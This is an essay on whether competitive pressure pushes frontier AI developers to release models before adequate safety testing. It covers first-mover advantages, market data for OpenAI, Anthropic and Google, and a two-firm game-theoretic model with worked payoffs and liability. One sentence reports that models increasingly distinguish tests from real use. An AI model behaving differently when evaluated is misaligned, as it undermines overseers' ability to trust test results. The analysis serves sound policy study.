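# Does competition erode safety in frontier AI deployment? First-mover pressure, and comparisons with drugs and banking

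## What is a race to the bottom in AI deployment?

In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers a standard because its rivals do or may, and all of them end up with a lower standard than they would choose together. In AI, the standard is usually safety, and the firms are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for users, data, staff and capital. Many people fear that a developer worried about falling behind will release a model before testing it adequately, that its rivals will do the same for the same reason, and that people who had no part in the decision will bear some of the harm.

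### The developers and the path to release

The leading American developers in late 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has spent heavily to catch up with them. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports the October launch of Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta calls competitive with the best models in the world.

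OpenAI and Anthropic are very close in model performance and revenue. In a November newsletter comparison in *AI*, Parekh (2026) gave their best models the same score and put annualized revenue at about $70 billion for OpenAI and $81 billion for Anthropic. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public that month at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

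The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build and release a model. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pre-train the model on that data so that it learns general patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for example by rewarding the outputs that people prefer, and alternate between refining and testing until the results meet their specification. They combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access or a filter for harmful requests, and release the finished system. After release, they monitor how people use it and correct faults.

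Deployment, in the sense that matters most for competition, means making a model available to outside users, in a product or through a programming interface. The developer's own staff may already have been using the model for some time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. Time pressure is easiest to see just before external release, because the developer has already paid for training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and each further week of testing delays revenue from customers.

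### What a developer could cut

Safety practice is everything a developer does to limit harm. It includes tests before release, such as evaluations of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to defeat the safeguards. It also includes the safeguards themselves, and the staff and computing power a company devotes to this work. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. With each model, a developer may also publish a system card (also called a model card), which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

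These practices can change what a company releases. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

A company in a hurry could shorten testing, loosen the conditions in its safety framework, publish a less detailed model card, or move chips from safety research to the next training run. Outsiders would notice some of these cuts and miss others, since developers keep much of their testing private. Independent assessors can help outsiders see a little more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside groups would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

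### Why each firm may rush

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model of about the same quality. Each can release now or spend the spring on further tests. If both wait, they split the market about equally and sell products with fewer faults. If only one waits, the other signs up the customers, many of whom will not bother to switch later. Alder's managers therefore decide to release now, whether or not they expect Birch to wait, and Birch's managers reason the same way. The firms still split the market about equally, but with less-tested models, and both would have preferred that they both wait.

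This race to the bottom depends on three conditions. First, releasing before rivals must bring a lasting gain in market share or resources, known as a first-mover advantage. If customers moved freely to whichever model was best that month, delaying a release through the spring would cost Alder little more than that spring's sales. Second, each firm must doubt the other's promises. Third, a firm must lose less from a faulty release than it gains from the customers it wins.

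That cost depends heavily on who pays for the harm. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. If someone uses Birch's model to make a fake sexual image of a stranger, for example, the stranger suffers and Birch may lose nothing. Liability is the part of the harm a firm causes that it must pay for, and more liability gives the firm more reason to test. But even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so a firm that considers only its own finances will give too little weight to a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

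If Alder and Birch agreed to test until summer, their race would end but the externality would remain. The public bears harms that neither firm pays for, so it might want them to test until autumn.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. For them, responsible development involves testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely effects on society, and being willing to delay or abandon it. They argue that in most industries customers, courts and regulators give firms reasons to develop products responsibly, but they expect these incentives to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and its developer may not be able to measure it well either. Much of the harm falls on third parties. Regulators struggle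 to write good rules for a technology that few of them know in detail, and companies can move to another country.

Competition then makes speed more valuable. When one company shifts money from safety to speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which companies have cut safety so much that winning is worth almost nothing even to the winner. They ask why this hasn't happened among drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the losses from a failure.

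Askell and colleagues call the result a collective action problem because every company would be better off if all kept up their safety work, yet each believes it would gain by cutting its own. The textbook definition requires that a company gain by cutting no matter what the others do, as Alder does. Askell and colleagues require only that it gain given what it expects the others to do. The difference matters in practice because a developer that would wait if it were sure of its rivals can still race when it is unsure, and reliable information about them might be enough to stop it. Trust is therefore one of the five conditions that they think make cooperation more likely. The others are large gains if everyone cooperates, large losses if nobody does, little to lose from being the only one to cooperate, and little to gain from being the only one to cheat.

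Companies that cooperate in this sense each maintain an acceptable level of safety work but still compete on everything else. Not every collective action problem between firms harms the public. In a price war, for example, the firms would all like it to end, but their customers would like it to continue. Harm to developers is therefore a weak argument for restraining competition, and harm to people outside the industry is a stronger one.

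The paper argues from incentives and does not measure what any developer did. It covers the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but allows that AI may offer no such advantage. It also treats companies as if profit were their only motive, while acknowledging that this is not plausible.

### How strong the pressure is

A firm has more reason to compete hard when extra effort does more to improve its chance of winning. In *AI Governance*, an essay on managing the arrival of advanced AI, Dafoe (2020) warned that developers who believe they are in an intense winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. Replying to a critic of the essay, Dafoe defined competitive pressure more exactly as how much a little extra effort raises a firm's chance of winning while its rival's effort stays the same. If p(x, y) is a firm's chance of winning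 when it puts in effort x and its rival puts in y, competitive pressure is the slope ∂p/∂x.

The slope is flat if luck decides the contest, and for any firm so far ahead or behind that more effort would change nothing. It is steep when rivals are level and effort reliably improves performance. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide on its own, since two equal firms may press each other harder than one leader and six stragglers. In the formal model in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, rivals similarly cut corners when they discover that they are close. By this reasoning, the near tie between OpenAI and Anthropic is a warning sign if extra effort can still move one of them ahead.

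In his reply, Dafoe uses "safety" to mean the part of safety that does not also help a firm to win. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files will lose customers, so competition gives its maker a reason to fix it. Dafoe is concerned with precautions that buyers do not reward. He also holds that a race can reduce safety even when only the racers are at risk. A firm may knowingly accept more danger to itself to stay in a close contest, and because whatever raises its chance of winning lowers its rival's, both put more into winning than they would if they decided together. The problem is much worse when outsiders can also be harmed.

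Bengio and colleagues state the trade-off between speed and safety more cautiously. They class it as a market failure, a case in which a company's incentives differ from what would be best for society. They write that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first, and that delaying a release for more testing risks losing them market share. They doubt that liability will reliably correct this, because harm from an AI system is hard to trace to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that builds an application on the model, the company that runs it, and the user. They do not estimate how often, or to what extent, developers give way to the pressure.

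OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote at the end of November 2026 that common safety standards would keep more cautious companies from losing out, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch. Their statement is some evidence that people who make release decisions feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence of how strong that pressure is, since a company may also want rules that slow its rivals.

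Competition between companies differs from rivalry between states, though governments can change what companies expect of each other. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that in September 2026 President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the technology down. A developer that hears this has less reason to expect a common rule that limits speed or risk for every competitor at once, and so less reason to expect its rivals to wait.

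### Three claims that people run together

People who describe a race to the bottom in AI deployment usually mix three claims: that competition makes firms release models sooner, that it weakens their safety practices, and that it increases actual harm. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a theoretical model in which all three happen together as more firms enter the market, but in the real world each claim needs its own evidence.

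A developer can release sooner without testing less, for instance by buying more chips, hiring more testers, or automating its tests and running them in parallel. It can also cut testing and keep the same release date, by moving safety staff to product work. Fried reported that when Meta launched Muse Wonder, it planned to publish a model card with some details that day and a fuller report later. Publishing the fuller report later is consistent with a rushed release, but it does not show that Meta ran fewer tests.

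How much harm results from weakening a safety practice depends on how well the practice worked. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on this, partly because few incidents are reported. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Dropping a test may do great harm if it would have caught a serious fault, but none if it would have found nothing, and outsiders can rarely tell which kind of test a company has dropped. Press reports of shortened testing, even when accurate, are therefore evidence about safety practice and only indirectly about harm.

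Harm can rise even if safety practice stays the same, when competition gives more people access to more capable models before anyone has prepared for them. Harm can also fall if an early release to a small group of users exposes a fault while it is still easy to fix.

All three claims are about what competition causes, so testing them requires a comparison with a market that had less competition. A developer that tests for fewer weeks this year than last may be responding to a rival, or it may have better tools or a model so similar to the last one that the old results still apply. The comparison is hardest to make for a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. If hurried releases doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, ten years would still most likely pass without one.

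## What does a developer gain by deploying first?

A race to the bottom depends on a lasting gain from releasing first, not just a few extra weeks of sales. The first developer to release might keep its early customers, collect data that improves its next model, attract scarce staff, or raise money for chips. The market has changed enough since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 that some of these claims can be tested.

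### Users

People tend to keep using a chatbot they find good enough, and leaving gets harder with time. Many assistants store information about their users, so a new one gives less useful answers at first. A business connects a model to its documents and software, writes instructions that suit it and trains staff to use it. It would have to repeat much of that work with another supplier. Economists call these losses of money, time and convenience switching costs.

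Choi, Jeon and Menicucci argue in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that these costs grow as people rely on personal agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and learn that user's habits. Korinek and Vipra think in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that user inertia makes it "vastly more difficult" for a competitor to draw users away. But they see less of the network effect that protects social media companies. A ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, and can leave without persuading friends to do the same.

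OpenAI is adding features that would make it harder for customers to leave. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's September developer conference, describes always-on personal agents called Dots and a shared workspace for people and agents. ChatGPT subscribers can now use their usage allowance in 16 other companies' products, and businesses can use money already committed to OpenAI to buy software from 32 partners. The shared workspace might create a small network effect inside a firm, since one employee cannot easily switch without their colleagues.

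Defaults favour whichever company controls the device or software that people already use. Google and Microsoft have built AI into Gmail, Google Docs and Microsoft Office. This helps a late entrant reach people who never looked for a chatbot, so users' inertia can hurt the company that deployed first.

OpenAI's early position was strong. According to figures Korinek and Vipra collected, ChatGPT accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, Microsoft's products running on OpenAI's models for another 30%, and Google for 7%.

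Among consumers, OpenAI still leads. When it announced a funding round in March, OpenAI (2026) said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and six times the web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. That comparison would miss people who use AI inside a search engine or an email program. In late September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

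These counts don't show market shares, because OpenAI's 1.2 billion is weekly and Google's 1.0 billion is monthly. A monthly count includes everyone who opened the app even once that month, while a weekly count leaves out most occasional users, so Gemini's weekly audience must be smaller than its monthly one, perhaps much smaller. But OpenAI called its figure "collective", so it may cover more products than ChatGPT, while Google's covers a single app. Many people also use both, so the counts overlap.

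Gemini's monthly audience grew by about 54% in a year, so OpenAI's head start did not stop a follower from building a very large audience. CTV News reported in August that OpenAI had passed 1 billion active users later than it first expected, amid stronger competition, and The Information put the delay at about seven months. But OpenAI kept growing, and these figures show no sign of existing users leaving in large numbers, so habit seems to have helped it keep users more than it helped it gain new ones.

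Business customers have been much less loyal to the first mover. Anthropic was so small in 2023 that Korinek and Vipra did not list it separately in their breakdown. By November 2026, its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, compared with OpenAI's $70 billion, according to Parekh. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its revenue roughly reflects business spending on Claude, although it includes some consumer subscriptions. OpenAI said in March that businesses brought in more than 40% of its revenue and that it expected this to reach half by the end of the year. Even at half, its business revenue would be about $35 billion, less than half of Anthropic's total.

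A company with a far smaller consumer following than OpenAI's now appears to sell more to businesses. This counts against one of OpenAI's main commercial arguments. In the March announcement, OpenAI called its consumer audience the "front door" for business use, on the grounds that people who like ChatGPT at home will want it at work, which is surely true of some of them.

The shift doesn't prove that businesses can switch suppliers easily. Much of the spending was new, and a firm buying its first coding agent in 2026 had no supplier to switch from. Agents that run continuously inside a company's systems are also too new for anyone to know how hard they are to replace.

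### Data

An early release may also improve the product. Customers rephrase questions, correct mistakes, and accept or reject what the model produces. Training on this feedback improves the model, which attracts more customers, who supply more feedback. Choi and colleagues think such data matters most for specialised tasks and for unusual requests, which developers find hard to anticipate before release.

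The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this loop data-enabled learning. In *Is knowledge power?*, they give seven reasons why it often provides less protection than executives expect. Several are easier to follow with some notation. Let a product be worth s + b(n) to a user, where s is its value without any customer data and b(n) is the value the company adds by learning from n customers. A leader with n₁ customers then has a data advantage of b(n₁) − b(n₂) over a follower with n₂ customers.

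If b is small compared with s, the advantage hardly matters. Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart televisions, which can collect huge amounts of viewing data even though buyers care mostly about the picture. For language models, Korinek and Vipra write that user data is "not the main source of quality gains". Most of a model's ability comes from computing power and training on large collections of text.

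A large b may not help either, if it stops rising early. Smart thermostats learn a household's preferences quickly, and Nest, which made the first one, now faces serious rivals. Suppose a chatbot company learned nearly everything useful from its first 100 million users. A leader with 1.2 billion users and a follower with 600 million would then have almost the same b. If learning instead rose in proportion to the number of users, the leader would have gained twice as much as the follower.

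The data must also stay valuable for long enough, which is a problem in AI because feedback about one model's mistakes is less useful once a new model no longer makes them. Rivals must also be unable to get a substitute, but they can hire experts to write examples, generate artificial training data with another model, or buy data from someone else. Sometimes they can copy an improvement without the data, because anyone who uses the product can see a new feature. They can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation.

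Hagiu and Wright add that a follower with less data but a better way of learning may still win. It gains more from each new customer, so it can afford to charge less.

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) also presents a formal model that separates across-user learning, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from within-user learning, where it improves the product only for that customer. A chatbot's stored memory is mostly within-user learning. It gives existing customers a reason to stay, but new customers have no stored memory with any supplier and don't benefit from anyone else's. Firms that have both kinds of learning are the hardest to challenge.

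The strongest argument for a lasting data advantage in AI is that a system needs heavy use to encounter rare situations. Hagiu and Wright note that a driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy with moderate use but need far more to reach 99.99%, and that the later gains are worth the most because lives depend on them. An AI agent that works unsupervised for hours may be more like driver assistance than like a thermostat, because one uncommon mistake can spoil the whole task. A developer with many customers will see more of these mistakes.

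There is little public evidence about what developers do with customer data. OpenAI's long-standing policy has been to train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and to exclude business customers' data unless they agree to share it. At the September conference it also introduced a service that checks business use for safety without storing the content. If businesses pay to keep developers from using their data, a developer learns little from some of its most demanding customers, and could have large business sales but only a small data advantage.

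Economists have not measured the loop well in any industry. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which generally favours light regulation, says there are few studies of data network effects and little evidence for the theory. With so few studies, there is also little evidence against it. In a policy article that accompanies *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in. That seems roughly right for chatbots, though agents are the most likely exception.

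### Talent

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and newcomers need years to learn. Bidding for these experts therefore raises salaries quickly but increases their number slowly. Korinek and Vipra report that these researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and strong colleagues, and that companies use access to chips to recruit them. New entrants often have to hire researchers from the leading companies and pay extra to persuade them to move.

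A successful release can bring in revenue and investment, which pay for chips. Access to chips attracts researchers, who build the next model. The release also shows potential recruits that the company can finish and ship good work, but there is much better evidence that chips attract researchers than that releases do. A company with a large computing budget could probably delay a launch by two months without losing many recruits, unless they took the delay as a sign that it had fallen behind.

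Staff are also an unusually insecure asset, since they can resign and take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, alongside a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other startups that year. Before ChatGPT, most AI companies published their methods quite freely. Korinek and Vipra say competition has since ended this openness, which probably makes hiring a rival's researchers a more valuable way to learn what the rival knows.

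Bidding for AI staff escalated in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Meta's technology chief called misleading. Meta also paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory. If Meta is right about the quality of Muse Wonder, which it launched in October 2026, a follower with enough money bought its way back to the front in well under two years.

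Few companies can spend that much. An early lead in talent may protect a developer from a startup with ordinary funding for a long time but give it little protection against Meta or Google.

### Capital

The argument about money depends on the others. In its March announcement, OpenAI described a "flywheel" in which more computing power leads to better models, then better products, then more customers and revenue, which pay for more computing power. It had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Investors cannot inspect an unreleased model, so a company's existing products and sales presumably matter a lot when it raises money.

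Rising costs make deploying first more important. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the largest models had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. If costs grow faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, where many firms lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge high prices. An investor who expects the same in AI may accept heavy losses now, and a developer may fear that one weak year will leave it unable to pay for the next model.

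But an early lead in fundraising has not kept later entrants out. In October 2024, OpenAI tried to protect its lead by asking investors in its funding round not to fund its rivals, whose valuations were then far lower. By September 2026 it planned to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up*. Anthropic, which had started years later, was worth nearly as much when it went public that November.

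Google hardly needs investors. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put the quarterly operating income of Google's parent company at $40.6 billion. Three such quarters would equal OpenAI's March funding round. Google's cloud business, which rents computing power and AI services to other firms, doubled its revenue in a year.

Exclusive access to chips has also weakened. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, but by March 2026 OpenAI was also using Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and even Google. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, finds that developers typically deal with several platforms without exclusive terms, which makes it harder for one company to cut off another's supply.

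The financial pressure to release early therefore varies between developers. Google can pay for a delay from its advertising profits. A developer that relies on outside investors, or has promised to buy more computing power than it can yet afford, has much more to lose from a late product.

### A lead inside the company

Another loop may not require any customers. AI models now do part of the work of building AI models, especially programming. Korinek and Vipra argue that this creates an intelligence feedback loop, in which a company with a better internal model makes faster progress on the next one, which then helps it build the one after that. Their example, from 2024, was Google's statement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. That share was already significant, and the figure is now old for this field.

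A simple equation shows how such a loop affects a lead. Suppose the ability A of a company's internal model improves at the rate dA/dt = g(A), where g depends on how much the model helps with research and how hard the remaining problems are. Two companies with the same g follow the same path, so one that starts six months behind stays six months behind.

But if progress is speeding up, the same six-month delay creates a growing gap in ability between the two companies. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the models get better at solving them, progress slows and the gap shrinks. Korinek and Vipra's prediction depends on difficulty not rising too fast. In their extreme case, a model improves itself without human help and its owner leaves everyone else behind. A follower can still shorten the delay by getting more chips, hiring a rival's researchers or copying a method.

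Choi and colleagues count this loop among the reasons why a company that deploys first may keep a larger share of the market. That seems to conflate deploying a model first with developing it first. The loop rewards a company for developing a model early and having its own researchers use it, which it could do without selling the model to anyone.

Release also has disadvantages here, because serving customers uses chips that researchers could have used, and a rival's engineers can buy access to the new model and speed up their own work. Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the feedback loop by giving outsiders prompt access to the leaders' best tools. That makes sense only if keeping the tools private helps the leader. But customers' money pays for the chips, so a company without another source of income cannot keep its models private for long.

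A company can therefore lead in development without leading in deployment. It might have the best model in the world internally and the third best on sale, and user figures would not show this. A developer seeking the development lead would want its staff to start using a new model as soon as possible. Time pressure would therefore most threaten the tests done before internal use, which outsiders are least able to see.

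It is hard to tell how strong the loop has been so far. Korinek and Vipra saw its effects in the rapid progress of 2024, but quickly rising spending on chips could explain much of that progress. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were nearly tied in late 2026, which suggests that neither company has yet taken a clear lead, at least in what they sell.

### The case for followers

Followers have some natural advantages. They know that a result is possible, so they avoid investing in ideas that fail. They can often learn roughly how the leader did it, and by the time they try, the same computing power costs less.

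In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

The leaders were also very close. The leaderboard used the rating system of competitive chess, in which a model that leads by Δ points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)) of comparisons. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so people would prefer its answer about 55% of the time, a difference most customers would struggle to notice.

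When products are this similar, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of supply, which economists call Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was near that point in 2024, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Prices for similar ability have kept falling. The September conference included GPT-6.1 Sol, which 赛博禅心 describes as close to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in ability at a fifth of the price. A developer that charges a high price for the best model may have only months before someone, possibly the developer itself, sells nearly the same thing for much less.

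Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down further. Meta began giving its Llama models away in 2023, when they were well behind the frontier. Korinek and Vipra argue that it did so because a late entrant with a weaker product had no other way to become relevant, and because Meta made its money from advertising anyway. Customers who can accept a model some months behind the best one pay only for the computing power to run it.

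Many businesses can also use more than one supplier. A program that reaches models through a programming interface can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and a company can test a rival on a small part of its work before moving the rest. Rijo reports that Google's interface was handling nearly 32 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a minute in October 2026, 40% more than three months before. OpenAI had reported more than 15 billion a minute in March. The dates are too far apart to tell which company was ahead, but Google has clearly found many buyers despite being a follower. Consumers have less reason to use several suppliers, because a fixed monthly subscription makes adding a second chatbot feel like paying twice.

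All this lowers the reward for being first, but developers have not obviously relaxed. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after a rival took first place on the leaderboard, and they doubted this was a coincidence. Fast imitation makes each lead less valuable, but it also keeps rivals close together, and close rivals feel the most pressure by Dafoe's definition. A developer may then release often just to avoid looking second best.

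### Which advantages last

Most of the evidence for a lasting first-mover advantage comes from the launch of the first popular chatbot. ChatGPT reached people who had never used a chatbot and became a household name, and four years later OpenAI still has the largest known consumer audience. Nobody has shown that releasing a somewhat better model six weeks before a rival has a comparable effect.

Whether managers feel able to keep testing depends heavily on whether they expect a delay to reduce sales temporarily or lose customers permanently. OpenAI's annualized revenue is about $70 billion, or $5.8 billion a month. If delaying a model by a month reduced that month's sales by 5%, the company would lose about $290 million once. If it instead permanently lost 1% of its customers, it would lose about $700 million every year at current sales. These percentages are invented, but they show how a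 small permanent loss can outweigh a larger temporary one.

Consumer habit looks like the most durable advantage of deployment, helped by stored memory and, where a company has them, defaults. Deep integration into a customer's work could prove even stronger, though Anthropic's rapid rise suggests that it had not yet secured the business market for OpenAI. Money helps any developer keep competing, but Google's profits and Anthropic's fundraising show that it doesn't depend on having been first. Shared customer data and leads in talent and model quality all look easier for a well-funded rival to overcome. The internal research loop might outlast all of these, and it gives a company little reason to hurry a public release except to pay for chips.

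An early release should therefore be most valuable when a new kind of product appears and customers have not yet chosen a supplier. Always-on personal agents may be such a product now. If so, the pressure to release early will be strongest when developers have the least experience of how the product fails.

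## When does competition make firms release too early?

When a new product is very probably safe, releasing it first can be both profitable and sensible, because waiting mostly delays its benefits. A firm releases too early when, for the reward of beating a rival, it takes a risk that the firms together, or the public, would rather avoid. Choi and colleagues built a model that distinguishes these cases and is simple enough to work through with a calculator.

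### Two firms and two periods

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, have each built an AI system that might be unsafe. In the first period, each firm either releases its system or tests it. If a firm releases an unsafe system, the harm happens in that period, everyone learns of it, and the firm withdraws the system. A firm that tests in the first period can release in the second. Assume for now that testing is perfect, so a firm that tests never releases an unsafe system.

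Five numbers decide what happens:

- λ is the chance that a firm's system is unsafe.
- L is the firm's liability for an unsafe system that serves the whole market. The unit of money is one period's profit from serving the whole market with a safe system, so L = 5 means five periods' profit.
- ρ is the correlation between the two firms' risks, from 0 (independent) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
- k is the market share that a firm keeps in the second period if it released first and its rival joined later. It lies between 1/2 and 1.
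- δ is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits.

A firm that releases alone in the first period earns 1 if its system is safe and loses L if it is not. Its expected immediate payoff is

Es = (1 − λ) − λL.

If Es is positive, both firms want to release immediately, and waiting would only cost them money. Their interests conflict only when Es is negative. An early release then loses money on average at first, and only later gains can make it profitable.

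What comes later is a larger market share, but an early start matters only if both systems are safe. If Birch's system is unsafe, Alder has the second-period market to itself regardless of who released first. Both systems are safe with probability (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ), and the early firm then holds k of the market instead of half. The gain from pre-emption is therefore

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2).

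If Birch tests, releasing now changes Alder's total profit by Es + Ep. If Birch also releases now, the change is Es/2 + Ep, because the firms split the first period's customers and the expected loss that comes with them.

Let λ = 0.2, L = 5, ρ = 0.8 and δ = 1, so that Es = 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2. These values are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real AI system. If both firms release now, each earns 0.316 over the two periods. If both test, each earns 0.416. Neither figure depends on k, because the firms start level in both cases. The payoffs when only one firm releases early do depend on it:

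| Early firm's later share (k) | Gain from pre-emption (Ep) | Lone early firm earns | Its rival earns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.230 | 0.446 | 0.186 | Both release now |
| 0.7 | 0.154 | 0.370 | 0.262 | Both release now, or both test |
| 0.6 | 0.077 | 0.293 | 0.339 | Both test |

At k = 0.8, Alder earns more by releasing now than by testing, whether Birch tests (0.446 against 0.416) or releases (0.316 against 0.186). Releasing now is therefore what economists call a dominant choice. The same is true for Birch, so both firms release and each gets 0.316, although each would have got 0.416 if both had tested.

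At k = 0.7, Alder prefers to test if Birch tests and to release if Birch releases. It is stable for both firms to test or for both to release, since neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse outcome, in which both release, to fear of missing out. Believable promises to test could prevent it, as in the looser kind of collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. At k = 0.8, such promises could not prevent it, because each firm would gain by breaking its promise even if the other kept its own.

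With the other numbers unchanged, rushing becomes possible when k exceeds about 63% and dominant above about 76%, so a modest advantage is not enough. Given the followers' success described above, a very high k is hard to believe for an ordinary model update, but it is more plausible for a new kind of product that people keep using out of habit.

The risk also has to be moderate for competition to make firms release too early in this model. At k = 0.8, the firms release against their joint interest only if λ is between about 17% and 24%. Below that range, immediate release gives them the highest joint profit. Above it, the expected liability is so large that both firms test without any agreement.

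One assumption behind the fear of missing out is questionable. When both firms release, each is assumed to pay only half as much for an unsafe system, because it has half the customers. This fits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but it fits a weapon built with a chatbot's help much less well, since one user may be enough. If each firm instead had to pay the full L however many customers it had, then at k = 0.8 Alder would earn −0.184 by releasing alongside its rival and 0.186 by testing, so one firm would release early while the other waited.

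### Why similar systems make a race likelier

Developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so a flaw in one company's AI system may well be in another's. In the model, shared flaws make firms less careful, at least when testing is perfect.

Correlation leaves each firm's own risk at 20% but changes how often both firms succeed. Both systems are safe 64% of the time when the risks are independent and 76.8% of the time when ρ = 0.8. The firms have to share the second-period market only when both systems are safe, so an early start is worth something only in those cases. When the risks are independent, Alder is more likely to succeed while Birch fails, which would leave Alder the whole market, so it has less reason to hurry.

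At k = 0.8, if the firms' risks were independent, the gain from pre-emption would fall from 0.230 to 0.192. This is less than the expected loss of 0.2, so both firms testing would become a stable outcome. Rushing becomes dominant again once the correlation between the risks, ρ, passes about 0.17.

### When tests are poor

Real tests miss some unsafe systems. Let β be the chance that a test detects one. When β is below 1, an early release also reveals faults that the test would have missed. If the two systems are similar, the rival learns of these faults too, so each firm may prefer to let the other release first.

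Suppose the firms' risks are perfectly correlated, tests catch 85% of unsafe systems, and being first brings only a small advantage (k = 0.55), with λ = 0.2, L = 5 and δ = 1 as before. If both firms test, each earns 0.261. If both release now, each earns 0.300, because they learn whether their systems are safe in time to withdraw unsafe ones before the second period. But a firm that tests while its rival releases earns 0.360, because it learns from the rival's experience and bears no loss if the system proves unsafe. The firm that releases alone earns only 0.240. So each firm tests, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both released now.

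Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. It is the reverse of the first example, since here the firms remain too cautious. They also find that it can happen without correlation. If being first brings no advantage and a system is more likely than not to be unsafe, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave the market.

This result assumes that harm stops when the firm withdraws the product. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that early release has no such informational value if the firm cannot withdraw its technology. That would apply to an open-weight model, and to any disaster large enough to end the market. The case for learning from early release is therefore strong for faults a company can repair but weak for the catastrophes that worry people most.

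As testing improves, the distortion, meaning the gap between what the firms do and what would be best for them both, can widen before it narrows. Better testing makes waiting more attractive to each firm, but it also raises the profit they could jointly earn by waiting.

### What liability can fix

So far we have used the firms' joint profit as the standard of comparison. This isolates the effect of competition, because a single owner of both firms would maximize that total. The public may prefer a different outcome, because profit leaves out some benefits and harms. A safe system benefits consumers by an amount C, on top of the firm's profit of 1. An unsafe one causes total harm D, of which the firm pays only L.

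Choi and colleagues show that a single firm chooses the socially best timing if

L = D / (1 + C).

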